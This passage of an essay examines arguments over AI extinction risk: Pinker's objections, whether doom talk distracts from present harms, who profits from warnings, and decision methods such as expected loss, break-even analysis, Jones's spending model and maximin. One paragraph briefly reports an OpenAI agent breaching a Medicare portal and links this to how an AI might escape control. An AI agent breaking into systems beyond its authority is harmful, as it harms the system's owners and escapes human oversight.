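It also matters who made the forecasts and how. A preacher's mistaken forecast of the Last Judgement is not evidence about the risk from asteroids. The blog post *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018) argued in reply to Pinker that past mistakes can't justify dismissing every new worry, and Pinker himself says that the Y2K panic doesn't prove all warnings false.

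Forecasts of smaller disasters are a better test, because someone survives to check them, but their record is also flawed, because people sometimes prevent the disaster. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that existing models had not predicted. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the hole, and later tightened it to phase the gases out. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world without these controls, and about two thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065.

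Someone who remembers the fear and sees no disaster could easily mistake ozone depletion for a false alarm. To tell a false alarm from an averted disaster, we need to know what would have happened if nobody had acted. For Y2K, the world spent about a hundred billion dollars on fixing software, but Pinker notes that many countries and small businesses did nothing and had no problems either. This is the right kind of evidence, though some of them may have been running software that suppliers elsewhere had already repaired. Ozone depletion had no such comparison group, but chemists understood the reactions well enough to simulate what would have happened without action. AI has neither an unprepared group nor an agreed model, so if no disaster comes, people may never agree on whether the warnings were foolish or useful.

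The ozone case is a limited precedent for warnings about AI, because Molina and Rowland proposed a mechanism that other chemists could test in a laboratory, and governments could measure the damage before most of it happened.

### Does fear make people give up?

Pinker considers fatalism the greatest danger of apocalyptic talk. If people decide humanity is finished, he argues, they have no reason to give up fossil fuels or press their governments about nuclear weapons. His evidence is a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looks grim and that "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love".

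That result can't show that fear causes fatalism. Gloomy people may be more inclined both to expect collapse and to look after their own. Someone can also look after their family and still vote for a carbon tax. Pinker leaves out another finding from the same survey, which Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley conducted. Almost 80% of all respondents agreed that people need to transform their worldview and way of life to create a better future. Many respondents must have agreed with both statements, so agreeing with the grim one is weak evidence that someone has given up.

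Some evidence suggests that informed worry leads people to act. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on existential risk, report that citizens who deliberate about a danger often become both more concerned and more willing to act. Citizens' assemblies on climate change, for example, have recommended sweeping policy changes. But people in an assembly hear experts and discuss remedies, which is very different from reading a frightening post on a phone. Pinker's worry may be justified when a warning gives people no way to act on it.

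### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Pinker says that humanity has a "finite budget of resources, brainpower and anxiety", and that adding exotic scenarios to the list of dangers makes climate change and nuclear war seem less urgent. Critics of the AI industry similarly complain that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. In 2023 *Nature* ran an editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Shendruk points to more than 1,600 cases in the AI Incident Database, including one in which a man blackmailed a relative with AI-generated sexual images, and fears that people thinking about extinction will worry less about such cases and about who profits from them.

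By 2023, calling concern about human extinction alarmist had come to signal which side of the AI debate someone was on. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes a conflict of identity between people concerned with AI's existing effects and people concerned with its future dangers. The conflict became public when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

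In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether the distraction happens. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophic risks without reducing concern about immediate harms. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms than existential ones.

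This is good evidence against the idea that a person has a fixed supply of worry about AI. It is less useful for judging institutions, because newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited sitting days. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas have made documented harms harder to see. Settling the matter would require showing that a regulator or funder did less about present harms because it was focused on extinction risk.

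After an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal, Zack Korman argued in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (2026) that the real danger from AI is mundane and that AI companies make it worse by fixating on a "coming machine god". Concerns about mundane harm and about losing control of AI overlap more than this suggests. A company that stops its agents from breaking into other people's computers makes ordinary breaches less likely and also addresses one of the steps by which an AI might escape control.

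Even if attention to extinction were proven to distract people from other problems, that would not show it was misplaced. *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* points out that Pinker's argument about resources begs the question, because whether people should spend money on the danger from AI depends on whether that danger is serious. If extinction were likely, concern about plagiarism and biased software would be distracting people from it.

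### Who gains from the warnings?

Some people suspect that AI companies profit from talk of extinction, either because it makes their products sound powerful or because frightened governments might restrict AI to a few large companies, which would shut out competitors. Marcus thinks that, whatever anyone intended, the main effect of a decade of doom talk has been to make the leading companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more each time someone says that AI will kill us all.

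In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Alexander replies that many people with nothing to gain share the worry. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparably bad. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, now campaign about the danger, while the third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and isn't worried. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, risking $2 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was discussing the risk in 2013, before either company existed.

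Alexander overstates one detail when he says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, because Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023. The resignation still helps Alexander's case, since Hinton left partly so that he could speak freely. The evidence as a whole makes a deliberate plot very unlikely. But it doesn't refute Marcus's argument, which is about the effect of the warnings. He already accepts that many of the people giving them are sincere, and sincere warnings can also enrich a company. However, he doesn't separate their effect from that of the products, which were improving quickly and would have attracted investors anyway.

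Attacks on the warnings can also serve business interests. Tyler Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports that industry insiders and political groups who want AI left unregulated have been promoting the claim that safety concerns are a paid influence campaign. Since there are interested parties on both sides, knowing who benefits can help a reader decide whose statements to check, but it doesn't show whether AI is dangerous.

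In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He believes this is why journalists assumed that two Anthropic employees must know best when they predicted a possible end of humanity. Ball thinks the proper response is to reject this framing, and that arguing over the probabilities misses the point.

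Ball is right that building AI doesn't make someone an expert on whether it could wipe out humanity, which also depends on biology, war and politics. He is less convincing when he treats the extinction story as the industry's own, because Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which he mentions, came out in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Rejecting a framing also doesn't settle whether AI could cause extinction, because how journalists describe an AI doesn't change how dangerous it is.

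In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) asks what people are trying to do when they state a probability of doom. Some forecasts are small talk. Others are bids for attention, and he thinks the AI companies have won attention at the expense of nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. A forecast can also build a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, advertised his successes heavily, although his methods did not work very well. Only some forecasts are meant to guide decisions, and even an accurate one may fail to do so. Harford says planners at one mainframe computer company should have hired a science-fiction writer, because they carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave no serious thought to whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles.

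That advice is hard to reconcile with the complaint that extinction scenarios are science fiction. If Harford is right, a concrete story about how things go wrong may help a regulator more than a percentage does, because it suggests what to guard against. He accepts that people need to discuss how to keep AI from killing everyone, and doubts only that exchanging estimates is a good way to start.

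### Can the fear itself be dangerous?

The gravest harms that Pinker attributes to apocalyptic thinking are wars and weapons. He says that fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that Saddam Hussein might have been developing, and President George W. Bush argued that waiting for final proof could mean waiting for a mushroom cloud. These cases count against the claim that a false alarm can at worst waste some money on precautions. In Iraq, United Nations inspectors were still looking for the weapons until days before the invasion, so the mistake was to act before they had finished.

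Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote *Democratising Risk* while working at two leading centres for existential risk research, in Oxford and Cambridge. They consider the subject vital but object to how the field studies it. They mainly criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which values the future chiefly for the vast number of happy, technologically enhanced beings it might contain. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity, so a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major technical progress would fall in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree with that classification.

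Cremer and Kemp also think the field favours speculative dangers over well-documented ones. Researchers ask which single hazard could kill everyone, and it is easier to tell a complete story about an AI that nobody has built than about climate change, where data constrain the story. Cremer and Kemp would instead ask how much each process adds to the overall chance of extinction, including indirectly. For instance, a warmer world might be less able to cope with a war or a pandemic. This criticism bears on how large the risks are, because it implies that researchers have ranked them wrongly, but it does not show that the speculative dangers are small.

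Cremer and Kemp warn of a "Stomp Reflex", in which rulers use fear of a threat to take powers that they then keep. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions underpin much of American surveillance today. The threat of sudden nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments had more emergency powers, even after allowing for how severe the disasters were. That is only a correlation, and countries that give their rulers such powers may handle disasters badly for other reasons.

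Cremer and Kemp fear that the threat of extinction would be the best excuse of all for drastic measures. They point to Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention might destroy civilisation by default. Bostrom described a possible defence of constant worldwide surveillance, in which everyone might wear a device with cameras and microphones. Although this could be read as a thought experiment, Cremer and Kemp reply that he published it in a policy journal, with a list of policy implications.

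This charge can't settle whether a danger is real. Nuclear weapons could kill hundreds of millions of people, and governments also used them to justify secrecy that may not have made anyone safer. Cremer and Kemp reach a very different conclusion from Pinker. They want researchers to take bans and moratoriums on dangerous technologies more seriously, and note that a 1976 treaty seems to have stopped states from developing weather modification as a weapon.

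To keep such measures from becoming a pretext, they would put them before assemblies of ordinary citizens, who would bear both the risk and the burden of avoiding it. Citizens may well be more cautious than their governments, as many have been about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. An assembly needs months to hear evidence and deliberate, which would be reasonable for deciding whether to build superintelligent AI but too slow in the first weeks of a pandemic. Citizens would have to agree on emergency powers beforehand and set a date for them to expire.

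## The view that every serious risk should get a rough probability

Many decision theorists and risk analysts want a rough probability for every serious risk, even if the estimate is poor, because an official who turns down a programme against an unmodelled danger has made a decision about that danger whether or not anyone estimated the odds. The probability they want is subjective, meaning that it measures how strongly someone believes the event will happen, and it usually comes from experts or practised forecasters.

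Supporters of this view mainly argue that every choice about a risk implies a probability for it. In the hypothetical ranking of a flood, an epidemic and an unmodelled disaster, the official left out the disaster, which had the same effect as putting its chance below 1 in 250 million a year. Nobody could object to that figure because the official never stated it.

A stated number is easier to challenge than a word. If a minister calls a pandemic "unlikely", one adviser may take this to mean 1 in 5 and another 1 in 1,000, without either noticing that they disagree. Probability theory also has a rule for changing a number when evidence arrives. Suppose the minister says 1%, and then a laboratory reports a result three times as likely if the pandemic is coming as if it is not. The estimate should rise to about 3%, and anyone who thinks the factor of three is wrong can dispute it.

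Numerical estimates also let people track which forecasters are right, as Metaculus pointed out in its reply, though the National Academies committee admits that there may be too few nuclear events for this to work. The committee wants risk analysis to inform decisions without dictating them. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent calls calculations and comparisons indispensable for exposing inconsistencies in risk policy. For example, a government might tolerate a danger in one field that it would forbid in another.

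Some philosophers reject the idea that choices reveal probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains that a choice looks the same from outside whether the person was indifferent between the options or undecided. A small discount can help tell the two apart. An official who is indifferent between a flood barrier and a disease laboratory should choose the barrier if it becomes slightly cheaper, but an undecided official may remain undecided. So an official who picks the barrier need not have had any probability in mind. A weaker form of the as-if argument still holds, in which the choice is defensible only if the probability lies in a certain range.

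### The coherence argument

In the 1920s and early 1930s, Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently proposed that a probability is a degree of belief. According to Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief*, the argument requires only that these beliefs cohere, meaning that they follow the mathematical laws of probability. The basic laws are that every probability lies between 0 and 1, a certainty has probability 1, and the chance that either of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their separate chances.

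The argument for obeying these laws uses bets. It assumes that someone who is 60% sure of something will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is true, and will sell one at the same price. Someone who is 60% sure that a disaster will happen this century, and also 60% sure that it will not, will therefore pay 60 cents for a ticket on each. The pair costs $1.20 and always pays one dollar, so the buyer loses 20 cents whatever happens.

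Few people contradict themselves so openly, but many do it less visibly when a danger has several parts. The National Academies describe an experiment in which people estimated the chance that a death in the United States has an unnatural cause. The average answer was about 70% higher when they estimated accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes separately and then added them up. Someone might say 30% for the whole and 51% for the sum of the parts. A bookmaker could then sell them tickets on the three parts for 51 cents in total and buy a ticket on the whole from them for 30 cents, with each ticket paying a dollar if the death has the cause it names. They would lose 21 cents whatever happened, because an unnatural death would make them collect one dollar and pay out another, and no ticket would pay on a natural death.

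Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of bets that guarantees someone a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the theorem that a bookmaker can always construct one against a person whose betting prices break the laws of probability. In 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved roughly the converse, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss to someone whose prices obey those laws.

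The argument is weak as a warning about money. People can refuse to bet, and most never meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them. They may also accept either of two bets but not both together. For example, someone with four dollars who needs two for the bus might risk two dollars on either bet, but not all four on both. Also, nobody could collect on a bet that humans will go extinct.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a narrower version of the Dutch book argument succeeds. If people judge bets by expected value and their beliefs break the laws of probability, they will regard each bet in some set as fair even though the bets together guarantee a loss. This is a fault in how they evaluate options, even if they never bet. A ministry with the same fault could move pandemics up its ranking just by splitting them into three entries and adding up the estimates.

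### Coherent numbers without evidence

The main objection is that a probability can be coherent without being well founded. Someone who gives a disaster a 1 in 1,000 chance is coherent if they also give a 999 in 1,000 chance that it won't happen. Someone who says 1 in a billion can be just as coherent, and no bookmaker can design a set of bets that guarantees either of them a loss. Narayanan and Kapoor's imaginary forecast of an 80% chance of an alien landing would also be coherent if the forecasters gave a 20% chance of no landing.

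The betting argument also depends on people having a single price at which they would either buy or sell. Someone who knows almost nothing about a disaster might pay at most one cent for a ticket on it and refuse to sell one for less than 30 cents. Between those prices, they would not bet. Defenders of imprecise probabilities think that a range like this can be the right response to thin evidence, and that a single number is more precise than the evidence supports.

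They distinguish the balance of evidence from its weight, which is close to the distinction Knight drew with his urn. If a coin has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses, 50% seems a sensible estimate of the chance of heads on the next toss. The same estimate seems sensible for a coin of unknown bias that nobody has tossed, because the evidence is equally balanced, but it has much less weight behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives the philosopher Adam Elga's example of a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say what probability to give to the next object being toothpaste.

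People who prefer precise numbers reply that the difference in weight shows up in how far new evidence would move the estimate. One more head hardly changes the estimate for the first coin but changes it a good deal for the second. Miriam Schoenfield's *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* argues that, on some plausible assumptions about measuring accuracy, someone who cares only about accurate beliefs cannot be required to use a range of probabilities instead of a single number. If so, any requirement to use a range when evidence is thin must rest on something other than accuracy.

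For a government, the reply works only if decision-makers receive the extra information. In a table, a 1% estimate based on fifty years of records looks the same as one based on an afternoon's guesswork. The guess could easily change to 0.1% or 5% after a year of research, so it makes sense to fund that research before committing a large budget.

### From expected loss to the value of an extra dollar

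Once somebody has supplied a rough probability, the unmodelled disaster can take its place in a ranking by expected loss. The result can be dramatic. When Boyd and Wilson made simple estimates for existential risks, several came out above all the usual natural hazards combined. (Multiplying also allows a minute chance of an enormous loss to outweigh everything else, which many philosophers consider a flaw.)

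Expected loss doesn't tell a funder what an extra dollar would achieve. To find out, people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, often multiply three factors called importance, tractability and neglectedness. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky first developed the approach around 2013, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave the factors these definitions in late 2014:

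- Importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- Neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

In the product, "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so both cancel. This leaves good done ÷ extra dollar, the figure the funder wanted.

Suppose the invented disaster has a 1 in 10 million chance of happening each year, which ties it with the epidemic at 500 expected deaths. The world spends $1 billion a year on the epidemic and $10 million on the disaster, and in both cases 1% more money would solve 0.1% of the problem. These figures are also invented.

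| | Epidemic | Unmodelled disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved by solving 1% of the problem | 5 | 5 |
| Share of the problem solved by 1% more money | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Cost of 1% more money | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Cost per expected life saved | $20 million | $200,000 |

Extra money does a hundred times more good against the disaster because so few people are working on it. But importance still depends on the unknown probability. If the chance of the disaster is 1 in a billion a year, the cost per life saved rises to $20 million and the advantage disappears.

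*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, turns the factors into scores in which two extra points mean ten times the effect. The charity is reasonably confident in a difference of four points, or a factor of 100. That confidence may be too high for an unmodelled risk, because the probability alone could be wrong by more than a factor of 100. The charity warns that different assumptions can greatly change the results. It does not believe that some problems are 10,000 times more effective to work on than others, although its scores imply this.

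Tractability is usually the hardest factor to estimate, especially for a disaster nobody has tried to prevent. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that tractability varies much less than importance and neglectedness, which makes a rough guess more acceptable. But *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* shows how someone could exploit this by widening the definition of a favoured problem to include related ones that are important and neglected, then assuming that the whole is about as tractable as anything else. This is particularly easy to do with a label as broad as "AI risk".

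### Break-even analysis

Gowers gave a simple example of such reasoning in October 2026. He wrote that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction from AI by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. He must mean 0.1 percentage points, since a thousandth of the world's population is a little over eight million. The result is the same whether the probability of extinction falls from 30% to 29.9% or from 1% to 0.9%. It does depend on the size of the reduction, which Gowers supposes for the sake of argument.

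Break-even analysis finds the smallest reduction in risk that would justify a programme's cost. For this, analysts need a monetary value for a life, which government economists estimate from what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

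Suppose a programme costs $1 billion a year and protects a country of 340 million people from a disaster that would kill them all. With each life valued at $10 million, it pays for itself if it saves an expected 100 lives a year. To do that, it has to lower the yearly chance of the disaster by 100 in 340 million, or 1 in 3.4 million.

The official now only has to judge whether the probability is above a threshold, rather than estimate it. That threshold depends on how much of the risk the programme would remove. If it would remove half, the programme is worth its cost when the probability of the disaster is above 1 in 1.7 million a year. If it would remove only 1%, the probability must be above 1 in 34,000 a year. If it would remove none, as with a stockpile of drugs that don't work, it isn't worth funding however likely the disaster is.

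Assigning rough probabilities is most useful when all the serious estimates support the same conclusion. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) estimates how dangerous new biology would have to be to cancel out the benefits of science. The break-even point is an average of about 0.16% of humanity dying each year, equivalent to a catastrophe that kills half of all people every 320 years. Forecasts from the 2022 tournament imply annual death rates of 0.0021% for the superforecasters and 0.0385% for the experts. These figures differ by a factor of 18, but science is still worth its risks on either one. However, the experts' figure is about a quarter of the break-even level, which is not a large margin when forecasters disagree this much.

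### Shulman and Thornley on government spending

Governments already use these methods for road safety and pollution. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply them to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, counting only catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates to calculate a risk of at least 17% over the next century, or about 1.85% over the next decade. That gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

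They propose a package of measures for the United States, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since at least five in nine people would die in the catastrophe, this would save about 181,500 expected American lives out of 330 million. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They then assume the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, and they discount the benefit by 7% a year.

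| | Cautious inputs | Inputs they find more reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the decade's risk | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Value of a life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Yearly discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Benefit | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit for each dollar spent | about $1.60 | about $20 |

The calculation gives no weight to people who would never exist if humanity died out. Americans already alive would gain about 80% of the years of life saved, and their share of the benefit, $517 billion, alone exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley think this matters politically, because a government that gave overwhelming weight to future generations could justify cutting pensions and medical care for a tiny reduction in extinction risk, and voters would not accept that.

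The weakest input is the assumption that the package would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The argument for it is that, across a huge set of imagined worlds that fit what we know about ours, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. This makes the claim easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. On the cautious inputs, the package costs more than it is worth if it cuts the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points.

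Their case is stronger than this suggests, because about $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs they itemise is for preventing pandemics, and they have a separate argument for that part. One estimate put the cost of Covid to the United States at $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad comes about once a century, lowering the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost each year. This uses an observed frequency, although a single pandemic is little evidence. There is much less evidence for the nuclear and AI measures, but they would cost at most $20 billion over the decade. On the same cautious inputs, they would pay for themselves by cutting the risk by about 1 in 32,000.

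### Jones on AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) asks what share of national income would be worth spending on that risk. He starts from Covid, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. Jones grants that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount, so he builds a model in which people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction.

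| Input | Main case | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of that risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's entire GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

Like Shulman and Thornley's calculation, Jones's main case gives no weight to future generations. After allowing for the ten-year wait, he values the rest of an average American's life at about 120 years of consumption. Halving a 1% risk to that life is therefore worth about 0.6 of a year's income. In his model, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the risk starts at 0.5%, the best choice is still to spend 8.3%.

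Jones then ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in about two thirds of the runs. In the other third it was zero, mostly because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it.

He gives a rule of thumb for when to spend nothing. The 0.6 of a year's income is multiplied by the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove (0.5) and by the number of years (10), and spending is worthwhile if the result is above 1. In the main case the result is 3. With a 0.1% risk it would be 0.3, and the best amount to spend in the model would be zero. The threshold is a risk of about a third of 1% over the decade.

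Unlike the forecasts in the science calculation, the tournament's forecasts for AI fall on both sides of this threshold, so Jones's approach doesn't settle the argument over probabilities. Spread evenly over the years, the AI experts' median of 3% by 2100 is about 0.4% a decade, just enough to justify spending. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 0.05% a decade, which is far too little. Spreading the risk evenly is crude, and anyone who expects superintelligent AI soon would put much more of it in the next ten years.

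Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year even if the chance of doom is as low as 1%. That figure assumes the danger is removed completely, which no proposed measure would do. Jones's model is more useful for setting a budget because it allows for measures that only partly work.

Nobody has measured how well they work, though. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP could achieve anything from nothing to almost everything, so the 8.1% is an average over possibilities he chose, and a different choice would give a different average. The model also assumes that returns to spending fall off smoothly from the first dollar. If a few cheap measures were unusually effective, they could be worth buying even where the model's optimal spending is zero.

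## The view that choices can be made without probabilities

Rough probabilities are enough to make a decision only if all the serious estimates lead to the same choice, and in Jones's model of spending on AI risk they do not. Specialists in deep uncertainty try to choose without deciding which estimate is right. They list the futures they consider plausible and the options a government has, work out how each option would turn out in each future, and look for one that would be acceptable in all of them.

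Choosing without probabilities is sometimes easy. In *'We simply do not know'* (2024), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein imagines a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits of anywhere between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody can say where in that range the benefits will fall, but the regulation is worth having because even the lowest figure exceeds the cost. The choice is harder when the best option depends on what happens.

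### One table and several rules

Suppose that a new technology is either harmless or dangerous, and that a government can allow it, require safeguards or ban it. The losses in this example are invented and could stand for lives, money or any other harm that officials can measure on one scale.

| Option | Loss if harmless | Loss if dangerous | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 |
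| Safeguards | 20 | 180 | 180 | 80 |
| Ban | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Under maximin, officials compare only the worst loss from each option and choose the option where that loss is smallest, which here is the ban. They would still choose the ban if safeguards led to no loss with a harmless technology and a loss of 101 with a dangerous one.

Under minimax regret, officials measure how much worse each option turns out than the best they could have done, and this difference is the option's regret. If the technology is dangerous, the ban is best, with a loss of 100, so safeguards have a regret of 80 and carrying on has a regret of 900. If it is harmless, carrying on is best, with no loss, so the ban has a regret of 100. Officials choose safeguards because their maximum regret is the smallest.

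Neither rule uses a probability, but comparing expected losses shows which probabilities would support each choice. If the chance of danger is *p*, the expected losses are 1,000*p* for carrying on, 20 + 160*p* for safeguards and 100 for the ban. Safeguards do better than carrying on when *p* is above 20/840, or about 2.4%, and better than the ban when *p* is below 50%. Two officials who put the danger at 5% and 40% could still agree on safeguards. An option like this, which does acceptably well across many plausible models or futures, is called robust. There won't always be a robust option. For example, the tournament's two medians for extinction by AI would fall on either side of the 2.4% threshold, so they would support different choices.

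The principle of insufficient reason treats futures as equally likely when there is no evidence about their probabilities. Sunstein calls it essentially arbitrary, because there is then no evidence that the probabilities are equal either. The result also depends on how the analyst divides up the futures. With two futures, safeguards and the ban tie at an expected loss of 100. Splitting "dangerous" into "dangerous through accident" and "dangerous through misuse" raises the chance of danger to two thirds, which gives the ban the lower expected loss. Splitting "harmless" instead reduces that chance to one third, and safeguards then have the lower expected loss.

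### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to turn "better safe than sorry" into policy, and its versions differ greatly in strength. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, calls this weak version unobjectionable. Under the much stronger United Nations World Charter for Nature of 1982, activities "should not proceed" if their possible harms are not fully understood. The Wingspread Declaration, issued by a meeting of environmentalists in 1998, also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

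Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, because precautions carry risks too. Requiring long tests for new drugs protects patients from harmful drugs, but other patients may die waiting for drugs that work. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal.

The expense of a precaution can itself do harm, since richer people tend to be healthier. Sunstein's example is a stricter American limit on arsenic in drinking water, which would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. Researchers disagree about whether costly regulation kills people by making them poorer, and their estimates range from one death for every $7 million to one for every $50 million. The arsenic limit would cause about 29 deaths a year at the first rate and four at the second. Someone who wants to be cautious therefore can't tell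 whether to support the limit without deciding which estimate is right.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein concluded that the strong version of the principle should be abandoned because "it leads in no directions at all". A version reserved for catastrophes would avoid many of these examples, such as longer drug testing, because they do not threaten civilisation. But both acting and not acting may risk catastrophe. If AI could cause one catastrophe and prevent another, as Cowen suggests, a rule against every action that might end in catastrophe would forbid both building AI and stopping it.

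Sunstein later proposed narrower principles for catastrophic and irreversible harms. For irreversible harms whose size and likelihood are unknown, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* recommends paying to keep open the "option" of preventing the harm later, while recognising that sometimes every choice risks such harm. This approach works best when waiting does little harm and the means of prevention will still be available.

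### When is maximin reasonable?

Maximin avoids the paralysis because officials compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended it for some environmental risks in a 2006 essay that *‘We simply do not know’* quotes at length. He imagines a choice between two gambles, one that pays $100 or gets you shot and another that pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If the chance of being shot were one in ten million, the $100 gamble might be worth taking. Without any idea of the chance, most people would choose the $50 gamble.

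Gardiner borrows his conditions for using maximin from the political philosopher John Rawls. The chooser must have no reliable probabilities, must care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and must find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic. He thinks climate change qualifies, because its harms are uncertain and possibly catastrophic, while the cost of stabilising emissions is manageable.

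In the invented table, if a loss of 1,000 would be ruinous and a loss of 100 would hardly matter, these conditions give a government good reason not to carry on as before, but less reason to prefer the ban to safeguards. It would have good reason to prefer the ban only if a loss of 180 were unacceptable and a loss of 100 were not, and if it cared little about losing an extra 80 should the technology prove harmless.

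Sunstein points out that the argument risks being trivial, because people should obviously pay a dollar to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe. Real precautions usually cost far more, and he doubts that governments can be indifferent to the higher energy prices, unemployment and poverty that all-out action on climate change might bring. He also notes that two of the cases other writers thought suitable for maximin, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now look badly out of date. These cases are a warning about the conditions for using maximin, since people can sincerely believe that a technology meets them and be wrong about what a ban would give up.

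In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein called the rule generally "a terrible idea" for regulation, though attractive in some circumstances. He defended it more fully in a 2024 article. Economists had objected that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin. For example, it would lead someone to turn down a 99.9999% chance of great wealth because of a tiny chance of disaster. Sunstein replied that the probabilities are known in such examples, while the rule is meant for cases where nobody has them.

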